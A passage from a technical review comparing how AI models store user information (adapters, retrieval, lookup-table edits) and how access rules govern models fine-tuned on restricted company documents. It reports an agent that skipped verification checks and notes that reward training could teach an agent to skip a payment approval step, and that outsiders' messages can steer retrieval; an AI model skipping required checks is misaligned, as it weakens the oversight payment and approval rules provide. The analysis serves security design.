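| Dual-Path Parametric Memory | 54.2% | 86.8% |
| The benchmark's own record of the user | 61.1% | 93.5% |

Using Doc-to-LoRA directly was worse than using no history. The new method's large lead over text is probably due partly to its training on thousands of examples from each benchmark. The last row also suggests that much of the difficulty is working out which facts are current and relevant. A company could also solve that problem by letting employees read and correct their own profiles.

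### Local edits

Because the term $BAv$ applies at every position, an adapter trained on facts about Bob also changes how the model handles text unrelated to him. Li (2026), in *User as Engram*, measured this on a model with 1.22 billion parameters. Adapters trained on individual users' facts raised the prediction loss on unrelated text from 0.730 bits per byte to about 2.5, averaged over 20 users. Li's alternative, which edits a lookup table inside the model, raised it by 0.00005 bits per byte.

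The table belongs to a design called Engram. At each position, the model converts the last few tokens into row numbers, reads those rows, and adds their content to its intermediate values if a learned gate opens. To store the fact that Dana's manager is Charlie, the software would adjust the 16 or so rows that the words "Dana's manager is" point to until the model continues with "Charlie". In a test of 16 facts, the edits changed nothing at any other position in the sentence. For each request, the server writes in that user's rows, runs the model and restores the originals. A hundred facts take about 88 kilobytes, compared with 14.2 megabytes for an adapter.

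The comparison exaggerates the harm an adapter would do in a typical product, because Li used a small base model without instruction tuning and trained for 1,500 steps per fact. On four instruction-tuned models, adapters improved the average score on indirect questions and worsened results for at most a fifth of users.

The edits also have limits. A question that ends in different words, such as "Who does Dana report to?", needs its own rows, and two facts with the same trigger words overwrite each other. The table cannot combine facts, so storing Dana's manager and Charlie's office does not let the model answer where Dana's manager works. With 100 facts stored, the model recalled 68% of them even when the question used the exact stored wording, whereas retrieval was nearly perfect. The method also needs a model built with Engram layers, and Li had to train four small ones because no trained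 weights were public.

### Style, recall and missing facts

A single personalisation score can hide large differences between these methods. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (Deng, 2026) compared per-user adapters with retrieval, measuring style and facts separately, mainly on Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model. Deng is an independent researcher working alone, and some of the paper's figures conflict.

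For style, Deng measured how well each method predicted the next words in stories by 50 authors. The adapter improved prediction by 0.473 nats per token, which makes the author's actual next token about 60% more probable, compared with 0.060 for retrieval. In blind comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the adapter's continuations about 60% of the time, but Amazon's Nova Premier tended to choose the alternative. On Llama-3.1-8B, the adapter's advantage over retrieval fell to 0.003 nats.

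The factual test used 50 invented users, with six questions about facts in each user's history and six about plausible events that were not in it. For the second six, the right response was to say that the event was not in the history.

| Method | Correct when the fact was in the history | Abstained when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Base model without history | 3.3% | 9.7% |
| Retrieval, with an instruction to abstain | 35.3% | 99.0% |
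| Adapter | 73.7% or 56.3% | 8.7% |
| Adapter, with a similar instruction | 70.7% or 42.0% | 53.3% |

Some entries show two numbers because the main results table and an appendix give different figures, and the paper does not explain why. Adapters recall more than retrieval on either set of figures. The abstention figures are the same in both places, and the gap was wider on Llama-3.1-8B.

Deng's explanation is that the adapter was trained only on facts that were true of the user, so its training included no questions whose right answer was "we have not discussed that". Recall and invention also seem to depend on some of the same weights. When Deng switched off one group of adapter weights in the later layers, abstention rose from 40.3% to 73.3% and recall fell from 42.0% to 22.3%. The same change in earlier layers had almost no effect.

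Retrieval's 99.0% score warrants some caution, because a system that always denied knowing anything would score 100%. The histories were about 3,000 characters long, short enough to fit into the five passages the software retrieved. So the facts were probably in the context most of the time, but the model often failed to use them.

Deng also tried sending each question to whichever memory suited it. A small classifier given only the question did this better than methods based on the model's confidence. But it also predicted from the wording, with 89% accuracy, whether the fact was in the history, which suggests that the two kinds of question were phrased differently. A question like "Has Charlie approved this invoice?" is worded the same whether or not he has. An adapter that almost never abstains might well answer yes even if he hasn't, so the assistant should look up approvals in the payment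 service's records.

The last test used real product reviews, and the adapter had to predict the rating from 1 to 5 that a user would give. It was right 31.5% of the time, while always guessing 5 would have been right 59.5% of the time. The prompt required a single digit, but 20.5% of outputs did not comply. Some read "4/5", and others continued the review in the user's style. It looks as if the model became less reliable at following a rule in the prompt, but without the base model's failure rate it is impossible to tell how much of this the adapter caused.

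Deng reports that restricting the output to the five permitted digits raised accuracy to 100%, but this cannot be the accuracy of the ratings themselves. The restriction can repair malformed answers, but it should leave well-formed wrong ones unchanged. Without the restriction, 63 of 200 answers were correct and 41 were malformed, so accuracy would reach only 52% even if every repair were correct. On a second set of ratings, accuracy under the restriction was 60%, about the same as always guessing 5. The experiment supports using a grammar to enforce a format, but it does not show that the adapter had learned the users' tastes.

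### Agents that reuse experience

An agent can also learn from its own past work, either by keeping records of earlier attempts in context or by training on them. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, Apple and UC San Diego, 2026) compares the two approaches on 109 tasks from four settings: a code repository, a suite of office-style applications, a simulated laboratory and a financial database. The agent, Qwen3.5-9B, worked through each setting's tasks in sequence, making 16 scored attempts at each task before learning from it.

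The weight training was a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. It compares each attempt's reward with the average for the group and adjusts an adapter to make the better attempts more likely. With the best policy for choosing which past attempts to keep, the success rates were:

| Success rate | Weights fixed | Weights trained |
|---|---|---|
| No past attempts in context | 28.8% | 37.0% |
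| Past attempts in context | 49.4% | 51.6% |

Most of the gain came from context alone. Training added a further 2.2 points, which is small relative to the variation between task orders, but it raised the average under all four policies, by 6.3 points in one case. The training method matters too. Self-distillation, in which the model learns to imitate the answers it gives after seeing feedback, lowered success to 27.1% when used alone.

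Having past attempts in context saved the agents from looking up the same documentation repeatedly, but it also led them to skip checks that the new task needed. On the database tasks, agents with past attempts in context increasingly submitted their answer without first testing it with a query. In one office task, the agent had to split a 119-dollar electricity bill between four people and request each roommate's share. An agent that relied on past attempts requested 31.25 dollars each instead of 29.75 and finished without rechecking the requests. It checked the final state in only 1 of its 16 attempts and succeeded in 10. After weight training, the agent checked the final state in 7 attempts and succeeded in all 16.

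Mirtaheri and colleagues caution that they have not shown that the extra checks caused the extra successes. This training is also limited for security because it restores only the checks that affect the reward. The agent failed the bill task if an amount was wrong, so reading the requests back was worthwhile. Asking for a second approver delays a payment without making it more accurate. Unless the reward counts the approval, the same training could teach the agent to skip it, so the payment service still has to enforce the approval rule.

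### Reading, deleting and revoking

To assess security, an approver needs to know whether a person can read the stored state, trace it to a source, delete one item from it, revoke access to it and restrict it to one user. Deletion is the most demanding of these. If the software built the state from a dataset $D$, properly deleting an item $z$ must leave the state that the software would have built from $D$ without $z$.

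| Stored state | Readable | Traceable to a source | Deleting one item | Revoking access | What keeps it to one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile or memory text | Yes | If each entry records its source | Remove the entry and any summary made from it | Stop loading the file | Software that selects the file |
| Retrieved history | Yes | Yes, to a document | Remove it from the store and the search index | Change the access control list | The access check during search |
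| Adapter trained on a user's data | No | Only to the whole training set | Retrain without the item | Stop loading the whole adapter | Software that loads the adapter |
| Adapter generated from documents | No | Only to the documents used | Generate it again without the item | Stop loading the whole adapter | Software that loads the adapter |
| Engram rows | Only through a log of what the software wrote | Through the same log | Restore the original rows | Stop writing in the user's rows | Software that swaps the rows |

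Some of the entries need qualifying. Doc-to-LoRA adds up separate changes for the pieces of a long document, so the operator should be able to remove one piece by leaving its change out of the sum. Dual-Path Parametric Memory blends the segments, and in the earlier example a trace of Bob's preference for Python remained after he changed his mind. Removing it fully would mean rebuilding the adapter from a history without the January request, which is much quicker than retraining. With Engram, Li recommends adjusting all of a user's rows together once there are more than about 30 facts, so the remaining rows could still reflect a deleted fact until the software recomputes them.

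Every option relies on ordinary software to load the right state for the right person, which the company can enforce. The options differ more in what happens after a mistake. If information about Dana's medical leave ends up in Bob's profile, an administrator can search for it, see where it came from and delete it. If it ends up in the training data for Bob's adapter, searching the adapter file won't find it. Asking the model won't establish whether the adapter learned it either, because adapters both recall facts and invent them.

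Combining text and weights can improve the answers, but it also creates a second copy of the user's information. Deleting a line from Dana's profile has no effect on an adapter trained on the same conversations. The company therefore needs a record of which data went into which adapter, and it must apply deletion requests to both the profile and the adapter.

### Choices for the four employees

This company should supply information as text by default, and train it into weights only when it is hard to put into words and the company would not mind the adapter's user seeing it.

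| Information | Where to keep it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's taste for terse answers with the code first | A line in his profile | He can read it and change it at once |
| The style of Alice's letters | A few retrieved letters, or an adapter if those are not enough | Style is the strongest case for weights |
| Facts about a person, such as Dana's working hours | Saved text with a source and date | Someone can correct or delete it, and a missing entry is visible |
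| The travel policy | Retrieval | It changes, and the answer can point to the passage |
| Dana's salary | The pay file, with an access check before retrieval | A copy in a profile or adapter would escape that check |
| Whether Charlie has approved a payment | The payment service's records | An adapter may invent an approval |
| How to fill in the payment form | Written instructions or past successful attempts in context | The agent needs fewer lookups, and the service still checks the approval |

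Alice's letters are the only item on the list for which training may be worthwhile. Because the style advantage in Deng's study appeared on one base model but not on another, the company should first test for it on its own model. Alice could compare drafts made with retrieved letters to those made with an adapter, without being told which is which. If she prefers the adapter's drafts, the company can train it on letters that contain no pay offers and load it only when she is drafting. The adapter then won't affect her payment requests, where the operator's rules matter more than her style.

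## Deciding who may use a model trained on restricted documents

An adapter trained on Alice's letters raises few questions about access as long as only Alice loads it. Sharing one is harder. Suppose the company wants a fine-tuned model, meaning the base model plus an adapter or a fully retrained copy, that knows its terminology and templates. It has five candidate documents with different readers:

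| Document | Alice | Bob | Charlie | Dana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1, staff handbook | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D2, pay file | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| D3, pay offers | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| D4, engineering manual | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D5, reorganisation plan | No | No | Yes | No |

Bob cannot open D2 or D3. If the company trains on all five documents and gives everyone the result, he can put questions about pay to a model that has learned from both.

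### How training removes the separation

The file store's software checks a separate access control list for each document. Training blends all five documents into one adapter, which the serving software can only load in full or not at all.

Language models sometimes repeat training text word for word. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) identifies repetition in the training data as one of the strongest influences on this, so removing duplicates helps. But a model can also leak the pay file without quoting it. For example, a model trained on pay offers might include a realistic salary when drafting an offer to a new engineer, even if the sentence appears in none of the originals.

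A search for copied passages would miss that. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a finding by Sander and colleagues that how much a model memorises verbatim does not necessarily predict what plain questions can extract from it. For this reason, *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) also measures whether a model discloses a patient's diagnosis in any wording.

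Average leak rates can mislead too. *TRAP* (2026) describes an audit of medical imaging models in which an attack barely beat chance overall, yet could tell almost perfectly for some patients whether their data had been used in training. Similarly, a model with a low average leak rate could still reveal Dana's salary.

### The rule and its older relative

Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper from Microsoft, propose a rule that avoids having to measure memorisation. A person may use a fine-tuned model only if they may read every document it was trained on. If $R(D)$ is the set of people allowed to read document $D$, and $T$ is the set of training documents, the permitted users of model $M$ are

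$$R(M) = \bigcap_{D \in T} R(D)$$

The rule is justified because anything the model reveals about its training documents, in whatever words, comes from documents its user was already allowed to read. The rule treats the base model as public, so only the documents added in fine-tuning count. With all five documents in $T$, the intersection contains only Charlie.

A similar idea in computer security dates from 1969, when Clark Weissman described the high-water mark in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system. A user could open any file up to their own security level, but the system relabelled the file with the highest level the user had open. If someone writing a secret report looked up a word in an unclassified dictionary, the dictionary became secret. Over time, files moved towards the top level, so fewer people could open them.

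A fine-tuned model inherits restrictions from its documents in much the same way under access control lists as under security levels, but lists can leave fewer people able to use it. Security levels are ordered, so combining a confidential file with a secret one gives a secret result, which everyone cleared for secret material can still read. Access control lists may overlap only partly or not at all. Two people may read document D2 and three may read D4, but only Charlie may read both, so only he may use a model trained on the pair. If he lost access to D4, nobody could use that model.

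The rule protects confidentiality but not integrity, because it depends only on who can read a document, not on who can edit it. If Bob can edit the staff handbook, his changes can end up in a model that Alice uses. The low-water mark, the integrity counterpart of Weissman's scheme, lowers a program's trust level after the program reads less trusted material. A company worried about the integrity of its training data would also have to check who can edit each document.

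### Choosing documents and users together

The company has to decide which documents to train on and who will use the model, and each choice limits the other. Bhatt and colleagues represent the problem as a bipartite graph, with documents on one side, users on the other, and edges only between the two sides. An edge joins a document to a user if the user is on the document's access control list. A node on the user side can also stand for a group, such as a mailing list.

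The training documents and permitted users of a safe model form a biclique, meaning that every user has an edge to every document. Alice and Charlie form a biclique with D1, D2 and D3 because both may read all three. Adding Bob would break it because he has no edge to D2 or D3.

If the administrator already knows who will use the model, the software goes through the lists once and keeps every document that all those users may read. For Bob and Dana, it would keep D1 and D4.

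Otherwise, the company has to weigh covering more documents against covering more users. Bhatt and colleagues suggest looking for the biclique with the most edges, where the number of edges is the number of documents multiplied by the number of users. Finding this biclique is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case. Checking every group of users is easy for four employees, who form 15 possible groups, but 40 employees form about 1.1 trillion.

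Their heuristic tries only the groups that already appear as the access control list of some document:

1. Take one distinct list as the starting group of users.
2. Collect every document that the whole group may read.
3. Add any other users who may read all of those documents.
4. Discard the result if it has fewer documents or users than a chosen minimum.
5. Repeat for each distinct list, then keep the result with the most edges.

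D2 and D3 have the same list, so the company's five documents give four starting groups:

| Starting group | Documents | Users | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, Bob, Charlie, Dana | D1 | Alice, Bob, Charlie, Dana | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| Alice, Charlie | D1, D2, D3 | Alice, Charlie | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Bob, Charlie, Dana | D1, D4 | Bob, Charlie, Dana | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Charlie | D1, D2, D3, D4, D5 | Charlie | 5 × 1 = 5 |

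A personnel model and an engineering model tie at six edges. Minimum sizes can break the tie, since requiring three users favours the engineering model and requiring three documents favours the personnel model. Counting edges also gives a one-page memo the same value as a thick manual. Bhatt and colleagues suggest weights as an extension. If the engineering manual counted as two documents, the engineering model would score nine.

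The heuristic can miss the largest biclique. Suppose a company has only two documents, one open to Alice, Bob and Charlie and the other to Alice, Bob and Dana. Each document's reader list gives a model with one document and three users, or three edges. Alice and Bob could share a model trained on both documents, with four edges, but the heuristic never tries that pair because no document has exactly those two readers. The resulting model is still safe but less useful than it could have been.

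Bhatt and colleagues expect such misses to be uncommon in large companies, where a few lists usually govern many documents. The heuristic is guaranteed to find the largest biclique if the best group of users exactly matches some document's list. Having few distinct lists also keeps the work manageable. With 100,000 documents and 200 distinct lists, the software compares lists about 20 million times.

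### Retrieval and shared conversations

The same reasoning applies to documents in the runtime context. *Permit* (2026) notes that retrieval systems often control access by filtering the documents they retrieve or by redacting sensitive fields in the final output. Filtering is safer because it keeps the pay file out of the context altogether. But checking only the asker's permissions is not enough when other people will read the answer. If Alice asks for a draft reply to Bob, the software could add a passage from the pay file to the context because she is allowed to read it, and Bob would then receive a reply based on it.

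Bhatt and colleagues therefore require that everything used in an interaction be open to all its participants. For an e-mail, this includes everyone copied in, and for a shared document, everyone who can read it. The fine-tuned model has to pass the same test, and if no suitable one exists, the system falls back to a general public model. For the four employees, this gives:

| Interaction | Documents open to retrieval | Model |
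|---|---|---|
| Alice asks a question for herself | D1, D2, D3 | Personnel model |
| Charlie writes to Dana | D1, D4 | Engineering model |
| Alice writes to Bob | D1 | Base model |
| Charlie writes to Alice, with Dana copied in | D1 | Base model |
| Alice replies to a supplier | None | Base model |

An outsider's message can also steer retrieval, because the search software may use the message's text to decide which of Alice's documents are relevant. Alice's review of the draft is weak protection, since Bhatt and colleagues show that a reply can carry restricted information in a form she would not recognise. Their check depends on who may read the information, so it does not have to recognise a malicious message. Alice's manager and a stranger might ask the same question about revenue, even if only one of them may read the figure.

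Administrators can also use a preview setting to keep external or untrusted e-mails out of the material Copilot draws on (Asböck, 2026, *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*). The setting is off by default, and switching it on would make Copilot less useful for answering suppliers.

When some participants are not allowed to see a passage, the system can ask for consent if a person reviews the draft, or leave the passage out if the assistant sends messages by itself. To give meaningful consent, Alice needs to know which document the assistant would use and who will receive the answer. She can reasonably agree to share something from her own mailbox, but the pay file belongs to the company, so her consent should not be enough to send it to a supplier.

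The system can check only the participants it has on record. If Alice gets an answer for herself and forwards it to Dana the next day, the original check doesn't cover Dana. The software could label each answer with the people allowed to read all its sources, much as the high-water mark relabelled files, and warn Alice before she forwards it to anyone not on the label.

### Filtering and differential privacy

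The rule would be unnecessary if the company could train on all five documents and reliably stop the model from leaking them. Bhatt and colleagues argue that existing defences cannot reliably prevent leaks, whether they clean the training data, filter the answers or change the training procedure.

Cleaning usually means removing names, addresses and similar identifiers. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* describes this as reducing leakage without necessarily eliminating it. Some documents are also sensitive for reasons other than the identifiers they contain. If the reorganisation plan proposes closing a department, removing every name does not hide the closure.

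An output filter has a different problem, because it cannot trace an answer to the training document behind it. Suppose Bob asks what a senior engineer earns, and the model answers 70,000 euros. The figure could come from a public job advertisement or from the pay file, and the answer would read the same. Data loss prevention tools look for patterns such as account numbers or salary figures, so they cannot distinguish the two cases. The company could block every salary figure for Bob, but that would also block public ones and still let through an answer such as "about twice what you earn".

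That argument is a convincing reason not to rely on a filter, although Bhatt and colleagues do not measure how often filters fail in practice. A filter that catches most obvious leaks could still be worth having as a second layer, especially where a document's access control list is wrong.

Differential privacy is the strongest alternative because it comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let $X$ and $X'$ be two training sets that differ in one document, and let $\mathcal{M}$ be a training procedure with some randomness in it. In the definition given in *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025), for every set $S$ of possible results,

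$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(X) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon} \Pr[\mathcal{M}(X') \in S] + \delta$$

A small $\epsilon$ means that adding or removing the document hardly changes which models training is likely to produce, so the model can reveal little about the document. $\delta$ allows a small probability of exceeding the limit set by $\epsilon$. The usual method caps how much each training example can move the weights, then adds random noise to the updates.

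The guarantee weakens quickly when the same secret appears in many documents. For a group of $k$ documents, $\epsilon$ becomes $k\epsilon$. Suppose D3 is a folder of 20 pay offers that all follow one pay scale, and the company trains with $\epsilon = 1$ per offer. Ignoring $\delta$, the factor is $e^1$, or about 2.7, for a single offer and $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, for the whole folder. The model might reveal far less than this upper limit allows, but the limit is too loose for an approver to rely on. To keep the folder's total at 1, the company would need $\epsilon = 0.05$ per offer and much more noise.

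Tests of fine-tuned models also suggest that differential privacy is difficult to use. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compared four defences and found that differential privacy sometimes reduced leakage the most, but was unstable, sensitive to training settings and likely to make the model less useful. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) notes that it generally needs large datasets and large batches, so a folder of 20 offers would be too small.

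More fundamentally, differential privacy hides what is particular to one document and lets the model learn what many documents have in common. The pay scale is common to all the offers, and the company wants it to be available through Alice's model but not Bob's. No value of $\epsilon$ for a single shared model can achieve both. The method makes more sense for a collection such as support tickets, where every user may know the general pattern and only individual customers need protection.

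### Lost usefulness

The rule forces a trade-off between how much a model can learn and how many people can use it. A model for all four employees can be trained only on the handbook, and only Charlie can use a model trained on everything. The documents that would improve a model most are often the restricted ones. *TRAP* makes this point about patient records and hiring files. Bhatt and colleagues do not report how many documents the chosen models typically cover, or how much worse those models perform than one trained on everything.

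The rule is also stricter than necessary to protect secrets. Even if D5 contributes only the date of the next staff meeting, only Charlie may use the model. The company could ask him to approve a redacted version of D5 and give that version a wider access control list. It could also train one adapter per permission group.

Retrieval can supply some of the information that the rule excludes from training. If the company builds only the engineering model, Alice cannot use it, but she can still ask the base model about pay, and retrieval can add passages from D2 to her context. The company had already planned to use retrieval for salaries.

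### Lists that change or are wrong

Permissions can change after training. Suppose Dana moves from engineering to sales and loses access to D4. The rule now bars her from the engineering model too. Software can enforce this without retraining if the company has recorded which documents went into the model. The software has to recompute $R(M)$ from the current lists whenever one changes, or each time someone tries to use the model. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that security must hold as lists change but leave this to future work.

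Tightening the access list on one document can bar almost everyone from using the whole model. If Charlie restricts D4 to himself, only he may use the engineering model until the company trains a new version without that document. Giving Bob access to D2 and D3, however, would let him use the personnel model immediately.

Incorrect lists are more dangerous because the rule is applied as if they were right. Companies have many files that too many people can open, and often nobody notices until a search tool makes them easy to find. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, recalls that the early Copilot had a "staggering" lack of guardrails when searching SharePoint, Microsoft's document store. Correcting the list later restricts access to the file, but not to a model already trained on it.

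The heuristic can make such a mistake worse, because it favours documents with many readers. Suppose someone accidentally opens the pay file, D2, to all four employees. The lists would then let Bob, Charlie and Dana read D1, D2 and D4, which gives $3 \times 3 = 9$ edges, while the next-best candidate has eight. The software would therefore choose the engineering model and train it on the pay file, and every check would pass. Before training, somebody who knows the documents should read the proposed selection and question any file whose access list is much wider than those of its neighbours. Microsoft's *FineACL* research project, which produced the access-control work, also covers attacks that exploit mismanaged access lists.

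### What Copilot Tuning does now

Microsoft built the heuristic into Copilot Tuning, a product that lets large customers fine-tune models on their SharePoint documents. In an earlier version, the person building a model chose the training files and the groups that would use the model. According to Microsoft, the software then excluded every file that those groups could not read and suggested other groups that would allow broader coverage. Only members of the chosen groups could use the finished model in agents. Microsoft also advised customers to treat each model as a copy of its training data, because the model stays the same when someone changes or deletes the originals.

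According to a Microsoft administrator guide, the later version takes a snapshot of the selected files and records their access control lists at the time of tuning. Subsequent edits to the files do not change the snapshot, and the data loss prevention and retention policies on the originals do not apply to it. The agent's owner chooses who may use the agent and can change that choice at any time.

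Microsoft states elsewhere that tuned agents follow the lists from the training data and return only information that the user may access. The two descriptions leave open whether the software checks current lists when the owner shares an agent or a user opens it. If it relied only on the recorded lists, it could keep Bob out of the personnel agent but would still admit Alice after she left the personnel department.

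Administrators need a dependable way to withdraw a model when an access list turns out to be wrong. Microsoft's guide is inconsistent about whether disabling tuning across the organisation also stops people from using existing tuned agents. Blocking the individual agent is clearer and restricts its use immediately. Deleting the agent also removes the fine-tuned model and the snapshot. If someone whose data went into a model makes a valid legal request to delete it, the customer has to retrain the model.

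Microsoft also says that reinforcement learning can teach a tuned model to avoid sensitive sources, such as documents tagged with access control lists. This could reduce unnecessary searches of the pay file, but it does not replace the permission check in the search software.

The product is changing again. itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a repost of a notice to administrators, describes a pause in tuning. Microsoft planned to discard unfinished runs after 20 August 2026 but keep existing tuned agents working. It also planned a public preview of the replacement, in its Copilot Studio software, from September and general release from December.

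In June, Microsoft had also announced a related service, then in private preview, in *Frontier Tuning* (2026). Microsoft promised that only people who could see the underlying data would be able to access models built from it, which is close to the position paper's rule. But the announcement describes a system that learns from each interaction, so the underlying data would keep growing, and each new conversation could add material with a different set of permitted readers.

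A customer can check how either product handles changing permissions with a harmless test document. An administrator tunes an agent on the document, confirms that a test user can open the agent, and then removes that user from the document's access control list. If the user can still open the agent after the change has had time to take effect, the customer has to update the agent's sharing settings itself whenever a list changes.

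## Keeping separate adapters for separate permissions

If a model is trained on several collections of documents, only people cleared for all of them may use it. The company can avoid much of this restriction by training a separate adapter on each collection and loading only the adapters the current user is cleared for. Charlie then benefits from every document, Bob benefits from the handbook and the engineering manual, and both use the same base model.

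The company starts by grouping documents with identical access control lists. Its five documents form four collections:

| Collection | Documents | Cleared users |
|---|---|---|
| Handbook | D1 | Alice, Bob, Charlie, Dana |
| Pay | D2, D3 | Alice, Charlie |
| Engineering | D4 | Bob, Charlie, Dana |
| Reorganisation | D5 | Charlie |

### An early system

In *AdapterSwap*, Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024) trained one LoRA adapter per collection. They also fitted a retriever, a small statistical model that ranks the adapters by how closely a request resembles samples from each collection. The software excludes any adapter the user isn't allowed to use and applies the highest-ranked of the rest.

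The test used pages from 21 websites as its collections. It gave the model the first half of a page that one of the adapters had trained on, then measured the model's perplexity on the second half. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability that the model gives to the actual next token, so a perplexity of 2 means a probability of about one half and 20 means about one in twenty.

| Base model | Right adapter available | Right adapter barred | Average of the two best-ranked adapters |
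|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 4.2 | 16.1 | 14.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.1 | 68.0 | 588 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.4 | 15.2 | 19.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9 | 28.2 | 34.8 |

With Mistral, blocking the right adapter cut the typical probability of the next token from about 53% to under 4%. The test measures recall of training text, so it is directly relevant to confidentiality but is only weak evidence of how well the system answers questions. The last column shows that combining adapters can be risky, because on three of the four models, averaging the two best candidates gave worse predictions than blocking the right adapter.

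The retriever ranked the right adapter first for 69 to 81% of pages. When it makes a mistake, the user gets another adapter they are cleared for, so the answer is worse but reveals nothing restricted. However, the retriever is not separated by permission, because Fleshman and colleagues fitted it on samples from every collection. Its parameters depend on the pay file even when Bob is asking, so the pay file could in principle affect which of his two adapters it chooses.

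### What the guarantee covers

Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, define what such a system has to guarantee. Let $S_u$ be the collections that user $u$ may read, and let $W_s$ be the weights that training on collection $s$ changed. A response to $u$ is relevant if the model generated it with the weights

$$W_{S_u} = \bigcup_{s \in S_u} W_s$$

plus any weights that do not belong to a particular collection. The access control is correct if every response to every user is relevant. Despite the name, the definition has nothing to do with the topic of the answer. A wrong or rambling reply to Bob counts as relevant as long as no pay adapter took part in computing it.

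An engineer can verify this from the serving code and a log of loaded adapters. Two conditions are easy to overlook. The login system has to identify the user and attach $S_u$ to the request where the user cannot change it. The shared weights also have to be trained without restricted data, since a common adapter trained on all five documents would carry pay data into everyone's answers.

Jayaraman and colleagues add a measurement, access advantage, to catch faulty implementations. An auditor puts the same questions to the system twice, once with the right permissions and once with permissions that have no collection in common with them. The system achieves an access advantage of $\alpha$ if

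$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{relv}(f(q), S_u) \ominus \mathrm{relv}(f(q), S_v)\right] \geq \alpha, \qquad S_u \cap S_v = \emptyset$$

Here $q$ is a question about the data in $S_u$, $f(q)$ is the system's response, $\mathrm{relv}$ is a score from 0 to 1, and $\ominus$ is a difference suited to that score. Suppose the auditor asks 100 questions about pay. If the system gets 60 right with the pay adapter and 8 right with the engineering adapter, the advantage is 0.52. All four employees may read the handbook, so no two of them have entirely separate permissions. The auditor would therefore need test accounts that can each open only one collection.

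The Utility Gap Index, one of the paper's two versions of the measure, is the average absolute difference in answer quality. Jayaraman and colleagues trained adapters for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on four datasets. The gap reached about 0.50 on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions which they divided into ten subjects. Gaps were larger with exact-match scores than with approximate-similarity scores, which give some credit to a plausible answer from the wrong adapter.

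The Domain Distinguishability Index uses membership inference, which means inferring from a model's outputs whether a text was in its training data. The auditor loads one collection's adapter and tries to distinguish that collection's training texts from another's. On the usual scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Jayaraman and colleagues treat a higher score as a sign of stronger access control.

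*PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues, 2026) interprets the same index the opposite way. Its adapters scored about 0.65 on average over three SimpleQA subjects, and the paper concludes that separate adapters do not guarantee privacy. The disagreement largely disappears once we specify which user is asking. Alice may read the pay file, so her model should show signs of having learned it. For Bob, the score that matters comes from testing pay records with only his adapters loaded, and it should be no better than the score of a system that never had a pay adapter.

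The eight correct answers in the example might be lucky guesses or a leak, and the size of the gap does not show which. The same comparison helps here, because guessing is the more likely explanation if the base model alone also gets eight right. These scores are averages, so they can reveal a broken system but cannot replace checking which adapters were loaded.

### Users with several permissions

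Jayaraman and colleagues describe three ways to serve the users. One of these, Activate, trains a separate adapter for each collection. Each training batch comes from a single collection, and the collection's identifier selects the adapter to train. If a user is cleared for several collections, the software loads their adapters together and averages the outputs. The adapters interfered with one another, and performance collapsed when more than two collections were combined.

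Merge combines the adapters in advance for each set of permissions in use. The method that worked best relies on singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into independent directions ordered by strength. In the version that Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues describe, the software averages the full-size changes from $n$ adapters and keeps the $r$ strongest directions:

$$\Delta W = \mathrm{SVD}_r\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} B_i A_i\right)$$

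Averaging two adapters halves each one's contribution. Two rank-8 adapters can use up to 16 directions in total, so merging them into one rank-8 adapter may also mean dropping half of those directions. Merge was more robust than Activate but still deteriorated as the number of adapters grew.

One proposed remedy is to keep the adapters' directions from overlapping. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues found that a merging rule designed to account for those directions had no consistent benefit over plain averaging. Both rules scored about 0.5% on SimpleQA with Llama-3.1-8B and 1.2% with Mistral-7B. At such low scores a real difference could easily be missed, and the paper's figures for the gain from a single adapter on this dataset differ tenfold between two tables. The result is therefore only weak evidence against the remedy.

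Union trains a new adapter on all the documents that a given set of permissions covers, without any merging. It performed best of the three. In effect it returns to the rule that a model's users must be cleared for all its training data, with one model for each set of permissions. With $n$ collections there could be up to $2^n$ sets, more than a million for 20 collections, though Jayaraman and colleagues expect far fewer in practice. The four employees have only three: Alice's, Charlie's, and the one that Bob and Dana share. Union would need three adapters here and Activate four, but Union would train on the handbook three times.

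*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) objects that role-specific adapters become expensive to train and maintain as roles multiply. This objection applies most strongly to Union. A company that trains one adapter per collection can add a role without further training if it can combine the adapters well.

### Choosing adapters by document similarity

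Lazier, Dhar and colleagues (2025), in *AC-LoRA*, use the similarity between the request and the training documents both to choose adapters and to weight them. Huawei's *AC-LORA*, the repository with the system's code, and Papernotes' *AC-LoRA*, a summary of the paper, describe the following steps:

1. Train one adapter per collection on top of a base model that has seen only public data.
2. Store an embedding of each training document, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and label it with the document's adapter.
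3. When a request arrives, filter out every entry that the user is not cleared for, then find the most similar documents among the rest.
4. Average the similarity scores for each adapter and drop any adapter below a threshold.
5. Convert the remaining scores into weights $g_i$ that add up to 1, and add the weighted adapter outputs to the base model's.

For an input vector $v$, each adapted matrix then computes

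$$W_0 v + \sum_i g_i B_i A_i v$$

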